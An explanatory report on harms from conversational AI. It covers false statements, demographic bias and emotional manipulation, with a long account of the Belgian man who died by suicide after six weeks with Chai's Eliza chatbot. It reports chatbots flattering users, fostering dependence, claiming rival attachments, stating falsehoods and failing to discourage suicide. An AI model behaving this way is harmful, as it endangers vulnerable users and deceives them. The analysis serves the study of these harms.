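# Harms of conversational AI: false statements, demographic bias and emotional manipulation, with the Belgian Eliza case

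## How chatbots are built and what counts as a harm

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Nearly all the well-known ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of human writing to produce text. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) put the number of people who use a leading AI system every week at 700 million or more. People use chatbots to draft letters, study, look things up and, increasingly, for company.

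Chatbots tell people things that are untrue. They portray or serve people differently depending on sex, race, age or dialect, and they draw some users into emotional attachments that a company can exploit or that can become dangerous. In one of the most discussed cases, a Belgian man whom the press called Pierre died by suicide in early 2023 after talking for six weeks with a chatbot named Eliza.

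### From predicting words to playing a character

A language model begins with one exercise, guessing the next piece of text. The pieces are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. Given "The capital of Belgium is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 to "Brussels" and a sliver to each of the others. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these guesses:

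p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

During pre-training, the developer runs the model over a vast collection of webpages and books, compares each predicted token with the one that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual token a little more probable. To write a reply, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Pre-training rewards likely text, and Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) point out in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* that a likely sentence need not be correct. The model also learns stereotypes that are common in the training text.

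A model at this stage continues text; it does not reliably answer questions. Given a request for a recipe, it may produce three more requests for recipes, because lists of requests exist on the web. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, fixes that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that OpenAI used shortly before ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote model answers to prompts, and they trained GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to imitate those answers. Next the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score r. In its usual form the score predicts a rater's choice between replies A and B:

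P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either one. If reply A scores one point higher, the rater picks it about 73% of the time. In the last step, the chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the chatbot towards replies that scored well.

Training GPT-3 with human feedback improved its answers unevenly. In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the new model's answers to those of the original model of the same size. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%, but the model did not improve significantly on two standard tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this training fits a chatbot to the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. If raters like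 agreement, training rewards agreement, which is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit. A reward model can also score something other than quality. Chai, the company whose app hosted Eliza, trained one to favour replies that keep people talking.

A pre-trained model can continue the lines of a pirate or a physician equally well. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how later training teaches the model to play one part, a helpful and harmless "Assistant". A company can then change the part with a persona prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before the user's messages, usually out of sight. "You are Mara, a warm and teasing old friend" is enough to change the model's name, tone and supposed life story. Companies can also train a persona into the model. In *Open Character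 Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this with 11 characters, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, and found training more effective than a prompt.

A model does not always keep its default character. Lu and colleagues measured how close three openly available models stayed to the Assistant during a conversation. Coding and how-to questions kept them in role, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one exchange with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Because this user was simulated and the models were smaller than those behind the leading products, the experiment shows that such drift can happen but not how often it happens with real people.

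### General assistants and companion apps

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, which their makers sell as tools for any task. A companion app is a chatbot that its maker markets as a friend, partner or character. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. Companion apps typically have a name, an avatar, a personality the user can adjust and a memory of earlier conversations, and they often send the first message. Some have tens of millions of active users, according to Bengio and colleagues.

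Assistants and companions are separate products, but users don't always keep to that distinction. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of how people perceive companions with a racial identity, notes that some people prompt ChatGPT to act as a companion. Others start using an assistant for work and gradually develop something like a relationship with it.

People see chatbots as human partly because of their language. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, so fluent text strongly suggests a person behind it, even to a reader who knows better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-like design, such as a first name or emotional wording, which a company chooses, from the human-like qualities that users read into a chatbot. Users can read in these qualities even when very little of the design is human-like.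 In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, and people credited it with understanding. Psychologists still call this reaction the ELIZA effect, and the chatbot that Pierre talked to was also named Eliza.

### Failure, harm and misuse

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did much to establish the practice of sorting these harms into types. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks under six headings, based on workshops and a wide reading of the literature. Three headings matter most here: discrimination and hate speech, misinformation, and harms from human-computer interaction. The others are malicious uses, information hazards such as privacy leaks, and environmental and economic harms. A revised version published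 in 2022 classed stereotypes and false statements as already "observed", but manipulation by a chatbot as still only "anticipated".

In this report, a false output is any untrue statement by a chatbot, whatever its cause. If the model made up the content, the output is a fabrication, popularly called a hallucination. Demographic bias takes two main forms. Representational harm means portraying a social group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, and quality-of-service harm means giving some groups of users worse answers than others. Manipulation means influencing a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it, though scholars dispute where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

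One reply can combine a false statement, demographic bias and emotional manipulation. In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman tells her companion app that she has enrolled in an evening bookkeeping course. The app replies that the brain stops absorbing new skills at sixty, that women were never much good with figures, and that it will be so lonely tonight if she goes. The claim about the brain is false, and the remark about women is a demeaning stereotype. The appeal to loneliness uses guilt to keep her in the app, and she can't check whether the app feels lonely at all. The false claim and the stereotype strengthen that appeal by making it seem sensible to stay at home.

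That reply is a *failure*, meaning a fault in the output, whatever the woman does next. *Harm* is what happens to her as a result. If she laughs and goes to class, there is almost none. If she cancels, she loses the course, and if similar replies arrive every evening for a year, she may lose much more. *Misuse* depends on somebody's intent. Suppose a nephew who wanted her savings had written the persona prompt to keep her away from bookkeeping. The reply would be identical, but the remedy would have to address the nephew as much as the model. Weidinger and colleagues make the same distinction, classifying unintended falsehoods under misinformation and deliberate disinformation under malicious uses.

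Commercial design is hard to place in this scheme. A company that trains a chatbot for engagement (how long and how often people use it) may intend no harm, but when the chatbot pleads with users to stay, it is doing what its training rewarded.

Harm can build up even when no single reply looks wrong. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that psychological harm cannot be identified from an individual reply, because an affectionate line may be harmless once but damaging as a nightly habit, and its effect depends on who is reading. They built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours, such as claiming emotions or presenting itself as better than human company, and treat each as a risk factor. In a set of multi-turn conversations, the flagged behaviours clustered within replies and across neighbouring ones far more than expected by chance. Counting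 isolated replies would miss that pattern, though the detectors do not measure whether anyone was harmed.

### Prevalence, severity and the denominator

Prevalence is the share of a stated total (users, conversations or answers) in which a harm occurs. Severity is how bad the harm is for the person it affects. Readers can easily mistake some other number for prevalence, as the most detailed count of harmful behaviour in companion conversations shows.

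Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected Replika users' posts to the app's largest Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Most of the material was screenshots, and after converting these to text they had 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers developed the categories and coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, coded the other 33,390. The table gives their counts and, in the last column, each count as a share of all the posted excerpts.

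| Category | What it includes | Instances | Share of harmful instances | Share of posted excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Unwanted sexual advances, antisocial acts, physical aggression | 3,539 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 2,676 | 25.9% | 7.6% |
| False or misleading information | Errors of fact, false claims about the chatbot itself | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
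| Verbal abuse and hate | Insults, biased opinions | 972 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Encouraging or trivialising either | 772 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Privacy violations | Implied spying or misuse of personal data | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| All | | 10,314 | | 29.1% |

False or misleading statements make up 18.7% of the harmful instances in the collection. That share would be the same whether Replika misinformed people in every second conversation or in one out of a million, provided the other harms rose and fell in proportion. It can also change when the number of false statements stays the same. If the 1,678 instances of unwanted sexual behaviour were removed, the share of false information would rise from 18.7% to 22.4%.

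Dividing by all 35,390 excerpts gives 5.5%, which is closer to a prevalence but still covers only what people chose to post. Replika had more than 10 million users by 2023, so roughly one in a thousand posted. It is hard to guess whether the posts overstate or understate the rates. People share what is shocking or funny, which inflates the rates, and some users provoked the behavior, as in a popular forum challenge to hand Replika a virtual weapon and see what followed. But a user who believes a false statement has no reason to post it, and the most painful conversations may stay private. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) calls the insights from such user-reported material "important but partial", which seems fair.

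The coding is also uncertain. The human coders found harmful behaviour in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 22.7%, compared with about 29% for the whole collection. Chance does not easily explain a gap that large in a random sample, so GPT-4o probably applied the categories more liberally than the people did. The manipulation count depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues define manipulation narrowly, as tactics like emotional blackmail and nudges towards in-app purchases, and count 365 instances. They separately count 639 instances of "control", including a reply urging a user to leave work early to spend time with the chatbot. Many people would call that manipulation too, and adding this category would nearly triple the figure. The study also counts 314 instances of biased opinions.

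Most of these entries record failures in the sense above. The study counts "actual harm" where users reported harm or expressed distress, and "potential harm" where the behaviour could have had bad consequences. The table combines the two and does not weight instances by severity. An excerpt in which Replika mistakes the French Open for a golf tournament counts as one instance, and so does each of the 304 in which it encouraged or made light of self-harm or suicide.

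The study sorts cases by who started the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part directly, which helps in assigning responsibility. A chatbot that insults a user unprompted is a "perpetrator", and one that raises drug use and recommends it is an "instigator". When the user starts the behaviour, a chatbot that joins in is a "facilitator", and one that approves or lets the matter pass is an "enabler". These roles point to different repairs, such as cleaner training data for unprompted abuse and better detection of distress when the user raises self-harm first.

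Even with good internal data, a company's figure for the same phenomenon depends on whether the company counts users or messages. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is about a million people.

Counts of reported incidents have no denominator. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe that a count can rise because people report incidents more readily, more people use the systems, or use leads to harm more often. They propose fixing the question in advance, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They apply this to US conversations in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, asking how many per year involve a chatbot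 encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. A public database of AI incidents held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases must come from three composite entries, one of which relies on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. Only six of the twelve entries concerned individual people.

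## The death of Pierre after six weeks with the Eliza chatbot

Almost everything the public knows about Pierre's death comes from one article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, which the Belgian French-language daily La Libre published on 28 March 2023. The newspaper interviewed his widow for about two hours and read the conversations that the family found on his phone and computer. It calls the couple Pierre and Claire, which are both invented names. The newspaper printed the chatbot's words in French, so every English version is a translation, and the wording differs slightly. Eliza promises Pierre a life together "in paradise" in one version and "in heaven" in another.

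Claire had not spoken to the press before her father saw Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches the ethics and law of AI at Vlerick Business School, discussing ChatGPT on the public broadcaster VRT. He wrote to De Ketelaere about his son-in-law, and she met the family and put them in touch with the newspaper. Claire wanted to shield her children from publicity and to spare other people what her husband had gone through. De Ketelaere sat in on the interview, gave the newspaper her interpretation of the exchanges and later filed a complaint against the company behind the app. She is therefore not a neutral witness, though she knows the case better than almost anyone outside the family.

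### Pierre before the chatbot

Pierre was in his thirties and had two young children. He worked as a health researcher and had begun a doctorate with his employer's encouragement. The results of his latest publication were worse than he had hoped, and he set the thesis aside, at least for a time.

Claire said he turned to climate change and read about it as thoroughly as he did everything. His favourite authors were Jean-Marc Jancovici, a French engineer who writes on energy and climate, and Pablo Servigne, who writes about the possible collapse of industrial society. He always kept a copy of *The Limits to Growth* at hand, the 1972 report warning that economic growth would run into the planet's physical limits. Claire said the first signs of trouble appeared about two years before the interview. His interest became an obsession, and he withdrew from his family into his reading. He told her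 that he no longer saw any human solution to global warming and placed all his hopes in technology and AI. He also became very religious.

Pierre went through a difficult period about a year before the events Claire was describing, long before he discovered Eliza. She pressed him to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment and, as Claire recalls, told him he was "an original". Pierre also saw another psychiatrist from time to time.

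### Six weeks of conversation

Pierre began talking to Eliza six weeks before he died. He told his wife, Claire, that it was a chatbot from an American start-up, and at first she paid little attention. He typed more and more, on his phone or laptop, until he seemed to have time for nothing else. Claire later compared Eliza to a drug that he took morning and evening. She learned what was in the conversations only after his death.

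De Ketelaere told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that the first exchanges were fairly standard for a chatbot. Pierre wanted to discuss overpopulation, the limits of growth and what new technology might do about either. La Libre found that Eliza had an answer to every question and adopted his reasoning almost systematically. It flattered him, never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries, as though programmed to reinforce his moods. Pierre was already frightened, and this sycophancy continued for six weeks.

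Eliza's replies grew stranger. When Pierre worried about what would become of his wife and children, the chatbot answered that they were dead, which was false. The newspaper does not print the surrounding lines, so a reader cannot tell whether Pierre took this as fact, as prophecy or as part of a story the two were making up. When he asked whether he loved Claire more than Eliza, the chatbot replied, "I feel that you love me more than her." It said it would stay with him forever and they would live together as one person in paradise. De Ketelaere adds that Eliza told him to separate his mind from his body.

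Claire says that the relationship at some point moved into "a mystical register", and that Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through AI.

La Libre printed all thirteen short lines of the last exchange. Eliza asks Pierre why he had not acted on his wish to die earlier, and whether he was thinking of Eliza during an overdose. He says that he was, and that he had been suicidal once before, after a Bible verse that he took to be a sign from Eliza. Eliza asks whether he still wants to join it. He says yes and asks for a hug, and Eliza agrees. The chatbot does not urge him in any of these lines to wait, speak to his wife or call a helpline.

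### Evidence in the logs

The public has only those thirteen lines and a few quoted fragments from six weeks of conversation. They show that Eliza claimed a bond with Pierre that rivalled his marriage, treated his death as a way for him to join it, and continued the conversation when he spoke of suicide. The claim that Eliza agreed with him throughout has weaker support, because it rests on the judgement of a newspaper reporter who read logs that the public cannot see.

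According to Claire, the idea of dying for the climate came from Pierre. The published lines do not show Eliza proposing it or responding to it. *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), in the Flemish daily De Standaard, said only that the chatbot "seemed to encourage" him. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) was less careful, reporting that Eliza encouraged him to act on his suicidal thoughts to "join" it and live together in paradise. This combined two disturbing remarks from the logs into one explicit invitation. La Libre places them in different conversations, with the word "join" in a question in the last exchange and the line about paradise in an earlier one.

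The best-supported criticism of the chatbot is that it failed to intervene, and people who disagree about the rest of the case accept this. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought no competent therapist would have asked the questions in the last exchange. He wrote that a professional might have recognised an imminent risk and urged immediate care. De Ketelaere said the chatbot should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word suicide came up.

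### Conclusions of the widow and the experts

Claire told La Libre that her husband would still be alive without Eliza. The newspaper reports that the psychiatrist Pierre saw from time to time felt the same, though it does not quote him. Pierre Dewitte, a lawyer and researcher at the university KU Leuven, said an extremely strong emotional dependence had led to the death.

These judgements deserve weight because they come from people who knew Pierre or studied the exchanges. But Claire had not followed the conversations as they happened, and neither she nor the psychiatrist could observe what Pierre would have done without the app. Marcus believed that the chatbot may have contributed, but he called causality "murky" and thought Pierre was clearly vulnerable already. Determining whether such conversations can cause a death requires evidence from many cases.

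The newspaper gives two different accounts of where Pierre's faith in AI came from. According to Claire, he had placed his hopes in AI during a long period of reading before he used Eliza. According to the article's closing lines, he became convinced through Eliza that robots and AI would save the planet. The chatbot strengthened a belief he already held if the first account is right, but was the source of that belief if the second is. Full, dated chat logs might show which is correct.

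De Ketelaere went further than the family and suspected that a person was behind Eliza's replies. Some contained exclamations or grumbling about work, which struck her as too human for a chatbot, and she concluded that somebody was amusing themselves at Pierre's expense. Her evidence is thin. In the same interview with Lovens, she said that the rules she found in the developers' online discussions did not allow developers to type replies in real time, although they could import extracts from human conversations to shape a bot's style. A language model trained on human chat will produce exclamations and complaints about work without anyone typing them. No one has produced evidence that a person wrote to Pierre in Eliza's name.

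She was also too categorical about memory. Eliza told Pierre that it remembered their earlier discussions, and De Ketelaere called this a lie because a chatbot does not remember. A language model retains nothing from one reply to the next, but the app around it can store earlier text and send it with each new message, which has much the same effect. Less than three weeks later, Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) wrote in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* that the app's chatbots do remember what users told them in previous conversations. So Eliza's claim may have been partly true.

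### Gaps in the record

VRT and the magazine *Knack* had known of the case for weeks before the article appeared, but neither had been able to adequately assess the link to the chatbot. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, Tim Verheyden (2023), who covers technology and society for VRT, explained why the broadcaster held back. He had asked the expert acting as the family's intermediary whether the man had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have had a psychosis, or was taking psychiatric medication. The expert dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, saying the purpose was to discuss how to prevent such deaths, not to examine one man. VRT decided not to interview the widow, and by then it was no longer welcome to do so.

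A grieving family has every right to refuse such questions, but the refusal leaves the case hard to interpret. Verheyden complained that people were pushing a story that was "just a little too simple". His first question can be at least partly answered. De Standaard states that the man had a history of psychological difficulties, and Claire described the hospital visit. But no diagnosis or information about medication is public.

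The exchange implies that Pierre took an overdose. Since he says he was thinking of Eliza at the time, it presumably happened during the six weeks, well after the hospital visit. None of the main press accounts explains when it took place, whether Claire knew or whether anyone treated him.

Claire also chose not to reveal the date of her husband's death. According to the article, she had been a widow for a few weeks, but it gives no exact day, so it can't support a retelling that does. The time between the last exchange and the death is also unreported. No court, prosecutor or medical authority is known to have published a finding on the case.

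It is also unclear which Eliza Pierre used. Eliza was the app's default chatbot, but Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) found that a search for the name also brought up several user-made versions with different personalities. The novelist Sheila Heti was unsettled by her conversations with the default Eliza, which she published in *The Paris Review* in 2022. Anyone who made a bot could set its name, its opening message, a "memory" describing its attitude to the user, and a prompt with a sample conversation or scene. They could also adjust its "temperature", which controls how random the replies are. Dewitte and De Ketelaere believe that the app sent these settings to the language model with every message. Without the settings for the Eliza that Pierre used, nobody can tell how much of its jealousy came from the company's training and how much from what a user had written.

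### The model behind Eliza

The most common error about the case is that Pierre was talking to ChatGPT. It goes back to the first report, in La Libre, whose introduction describes a chatbot using ChatGPT technology. The Brussels Times attributed the technology to OpenAI and corrected itself on 29 March. The mistake remains in an entry in an international incident monitor, OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), where an AI system wrote both a summary that correctly names GPT-J and an explanation that refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot".

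GPT-J is an openly available language model with six billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The research group EleutherAI built it as an alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3 and trained it on the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets that includes books, scientific papers, film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. Chai Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, then fine-tuned it over several rounds, partly with human feedback. Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work.

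His statement bears on who was responsible, because OpenAI had no part in training the chatbot that Pierre used. The case is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT would have replied. It concerns a small model that a start-up had tuned for emotional engagement and sold as a friend. Despite its name, Eliza has no technical connection with Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s.

Some retellings contain smaller errors. Marcus wrote that the conversations lasted months, and The Washington Post's *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) called the man Dutch.

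### Journalists try the app

Two newsrooms tested Chai's app, De Standaard before the company changed it and another afterwards. De Standaard's reporters created a chatbot named Shirley and wrote to it as a depressed person. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, but within a few more messages it suggested crime, then killing someone, and finally told the supposed user to go ahead if they wanted to die. The app raised no alarm, either then or in an earlier conversation about suicide, and never referred the reporters to a helpline, although most social networks did so at the time. It had a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off. It allowed 70 free messages a day and repeatedly prompted the reporters to subscribe for €14 a month.

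The newspaper sent a screenshot to Rialan, who answered that the bots "are meant to be friends" and that Chai had never intended to hurt anyone. He said the company was a very small team working hard on safety. A few days later he sent back a screenshot of a message advising users to contact an aid organisation. He said the message had been appearing since Monday whenever someone mentioned suicide. That Monday was apparently 27 March, the day before Claire's interview came out.

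William Beauchamp, Chai's other founder, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature from the moment it heard of the death. He described it as a helpful text "underneath" the conversation, similar to the notices on Twitter and Instagram. In his example, a user asks a bot named Emiko what it thinks of suicide and receives a mildly disapproving reply and a referral to a hotline.

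Vice then tried the app and still obtained very harmful content, including information about methods. The article is not quite consistent about how easily this happened. It first says that the app needed very little prompting, but later says that the reporter explicitly asked for help with dying. The second description is more specific, and it makes the test a little less like Pierre's conversations, since he made no such request in the published lines. The failure is still serious, because a person in crisis may ask for the same help.

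The result also suggests a weakness in Chai's fix, because a notice underneath a reply does not change the reply. If Chai did nothing else, the language model could keep producing the kind of reply its training favoured, with a phone number below it. A safer design would also check the model's reply before the user sees it, or end the role-play once the user mentions suicide.

Neither newsroom measured how often the app failed. Each reported on a handful of conversations in which journalists were looking for failures, and De Standaard used a bot it had made itself without publishing the settings. The tests do show that the missing safeguard in Pierre's last exchange was not a one-off, because journalists could reproduce the failure within days.

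Later checks suggest that the problem lasted. Guido Scorza, who sat on the board of the Italian privacy regulator, told a companion on Chai that he was tired of living. By his account, published in September 2024, it encouraged the thought. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, demanded information from Chai and three other companion services in October 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. During the period it examined, Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, and it did not check all of its models' outputs for harmful material. This is stronger evidence than the earlier tests because it comes from a formal inquiry to the company rather than a few trial chats. The 2023 message had either disappeared by then or never reached all users.

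### Belgium's response

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken to the family the week before the article appeared. On the day of publication he called the death a serious precedent and said it was essential to establish who bears responsibility in such cases. Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* quotes him as saying that no technology allows "content publishers to avoid their own responsibilities". The phrase does not fit chatbots well because no publisher has written or read their text in advance, which is part of why responsibility is hard to assign. The story ends with the number of the Belgian suicide line, 1813, the kind of referral that Eliza had not given.

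Michel set up a working group on the AI Act, the European Union's artificial intelligence law, then still in draft. The Brussels Times reported that the group would study the text and propose adjustments. De Ketelaere wanted the European Commission to move chatbots of this kind into the "high risk" or "unacceptable" category. She compared them with medicines, which companies must test for side effects before selling them, and asked for information campaigns aimed first at doctors, psychologists and psychiatrists.

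At the end of March she and Dewitte joined three other academics, Nathalie Smuha, Mark Coeckelbergh and Yves Poullet, in an open letter titled *We are not ready for manipulative AI*. They argued that the danger lies in people's emotional response to chatbots that imitate human beings, and they called for urgent action. A separate, better-known letter that month, signed by Marcus and some Belgian scientists, asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

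One reader of the essay in which Marcus discussed the case objected that people also cannot help responding to King Lear or Batman, and that Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides after 1774. The comparison is a fair warning against treating chatbots as uniquely dangerous. But a novel has the same words for everyone, while Eliza asked Pierre whether he still wanted to join it, a question that built on what he had just said.

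### Complaints and an investigation

Dewitte and De Ketelaere filed a complaint with Belgium's data protection authority on 15 April 2023. They argued that existing European privacy law applies to Chai, although the company has no office in Belgium, because it offers its service to people there and monitors their behaviour. They asked the authority's inspectors to find out what personal data the app collects and why. They also noted that Chai's privacy policy did not mention that the company processed the content of conversations.

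A second complaint went to the federal economy ministry on 3 June. *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) treats the app as an unsafe product under Belgian consumer law. It objects that Chai marketed the bots as friends without adequate warning of false, sexual or violent messages, and that minors could use an app supposedly restricted to people aged 17 and over. It also alleges that interaction with the chatbot "contributed to a suicide", but cites press reports and offers no new evidence.

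In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte explained why the complainants had chosen Chai over several rivals. Chai let outside developers build bots and rewarded them for holding users' attention, which in his view shifted part of the safety work onto people with no incentive to do it. The company also publicly ranked chatbots by engagement and average conversation length. The complainants wanted a rule that such apps be released to the public only after a full risk assessment. Dewitte dismissed the crisis message as the kind of patch companies add when journalists or regulators press them.

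The first visible development came more than a year later, in July 2024, when the Belgian authorities opened an investigation into Chai. The Washington Post revealed the investigation that December and traced it to a complaint by Dewitte. The newspaper did not name the authority in charge, and Chai did not respond to its request for comment. By then the average user was spending 72 minutes a day in the app, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. As of December 2026, neither an outcome of the investigation nor a lawsuit by Pierre's family appears to have become public.

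## False statements: kinds, causes and measured rates

Eliza's claim that Pierre's family was dead was an extreme case, but chatbots also get ordinary facts wrong, such as who is pope or whether an airline owes a passenger a refund. These errors have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Five kinds of false output

In a fabrication, the model makes up the content. When the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer included quotations attributed to a trade union and the city council that journalists could not find anywhere. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.

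A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood found online. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American public radio network NPR asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine.

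Misreporting a source is a different fault, because the model has the correct text available. Google's Gemini stated that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

Some false statements were once true but are now out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death. In response to a question about bird flu, Copilot described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006.

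The fifth kind is acceptance of a false premise in the user's question. The British consumer group Which? deliberately put a wrong £25,000 allowance into a question about money. According to TechRound, two chatbots failed to correct it and gave guidance that could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a true premise. When Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

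A single answer can contain several of these faults. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The reply presented a satirical radio sketch as fact, altered a quotation from it and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

### Untrue lines from a character

Companion apps make it harder to decide what counts as a false statement. Suppose an app plays a lighthouse keeper called Tom, who writes that he burned his hand on the lamp this morning. Neither the lamp nor the hand exists, but a user who set up the role-play has not received false information about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model should not produce confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, such as when someone asks for fiction.

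Suppose the user comes to believe that Tom, the lighthouse keeper, is real and offers to pay for a doctor. That belief alone does not make the story a lie, just as Conan Doyle did not deceive the readers who wrote to Sherlock Holmes for help. But unlike a novel, an app can answer questions. If the user asks, "Are you really hurt?" and the app answers yes, it has made a false statement in reply to a sincere question. What the statement is about also matters. If Tom says that two medicines are safe to take together, the claim is about the user's own body, and the user may act on it regardless of whether it comes from a fictional character.

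A workable rule is to count an untrue line from a companion app's character as a false output if it makes a claim about the user's real life or answers a sincere question, and to treat anything else as fiction. Fiction still misinforms a user who believes it, so a developer who can see signs of that belief has good reason to make the app break character. Researchers often cannot tell from a screenshot whether a question was sincere, so counts of false statements in companion apps are less certain than counts for news questions.

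### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pre-training explains part of the problem. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so the model must have seen the date in its training text. Einstein's birthday appears there many times, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. The paper estimates how many facts are missing with a method from Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species that appear only once in it, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from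 pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had already proved a simpler version of this result.

The newer paper also proves a more general bound. It imagines using the model to sort a mixture of statements, half true and half randomly chosen errors, into valid and invalid. The model's error rate when it writes is then tied to its error rate when it sorts:

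err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, and err_sort is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. This ratio is tiny for birthdays, because each correct date has 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the facts, as when it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Ordinary pre-training tends to make δ small. When both subtracted terms are small, a model that missorts 10% of the mixture must write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

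This does not make fabrication inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, though it would be a poor model of language. Companies could train a chatbot partway toward this behavior after pre-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models has given companies little reason to do so.

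Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing pays whenever p is above zero. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charging t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then pays only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

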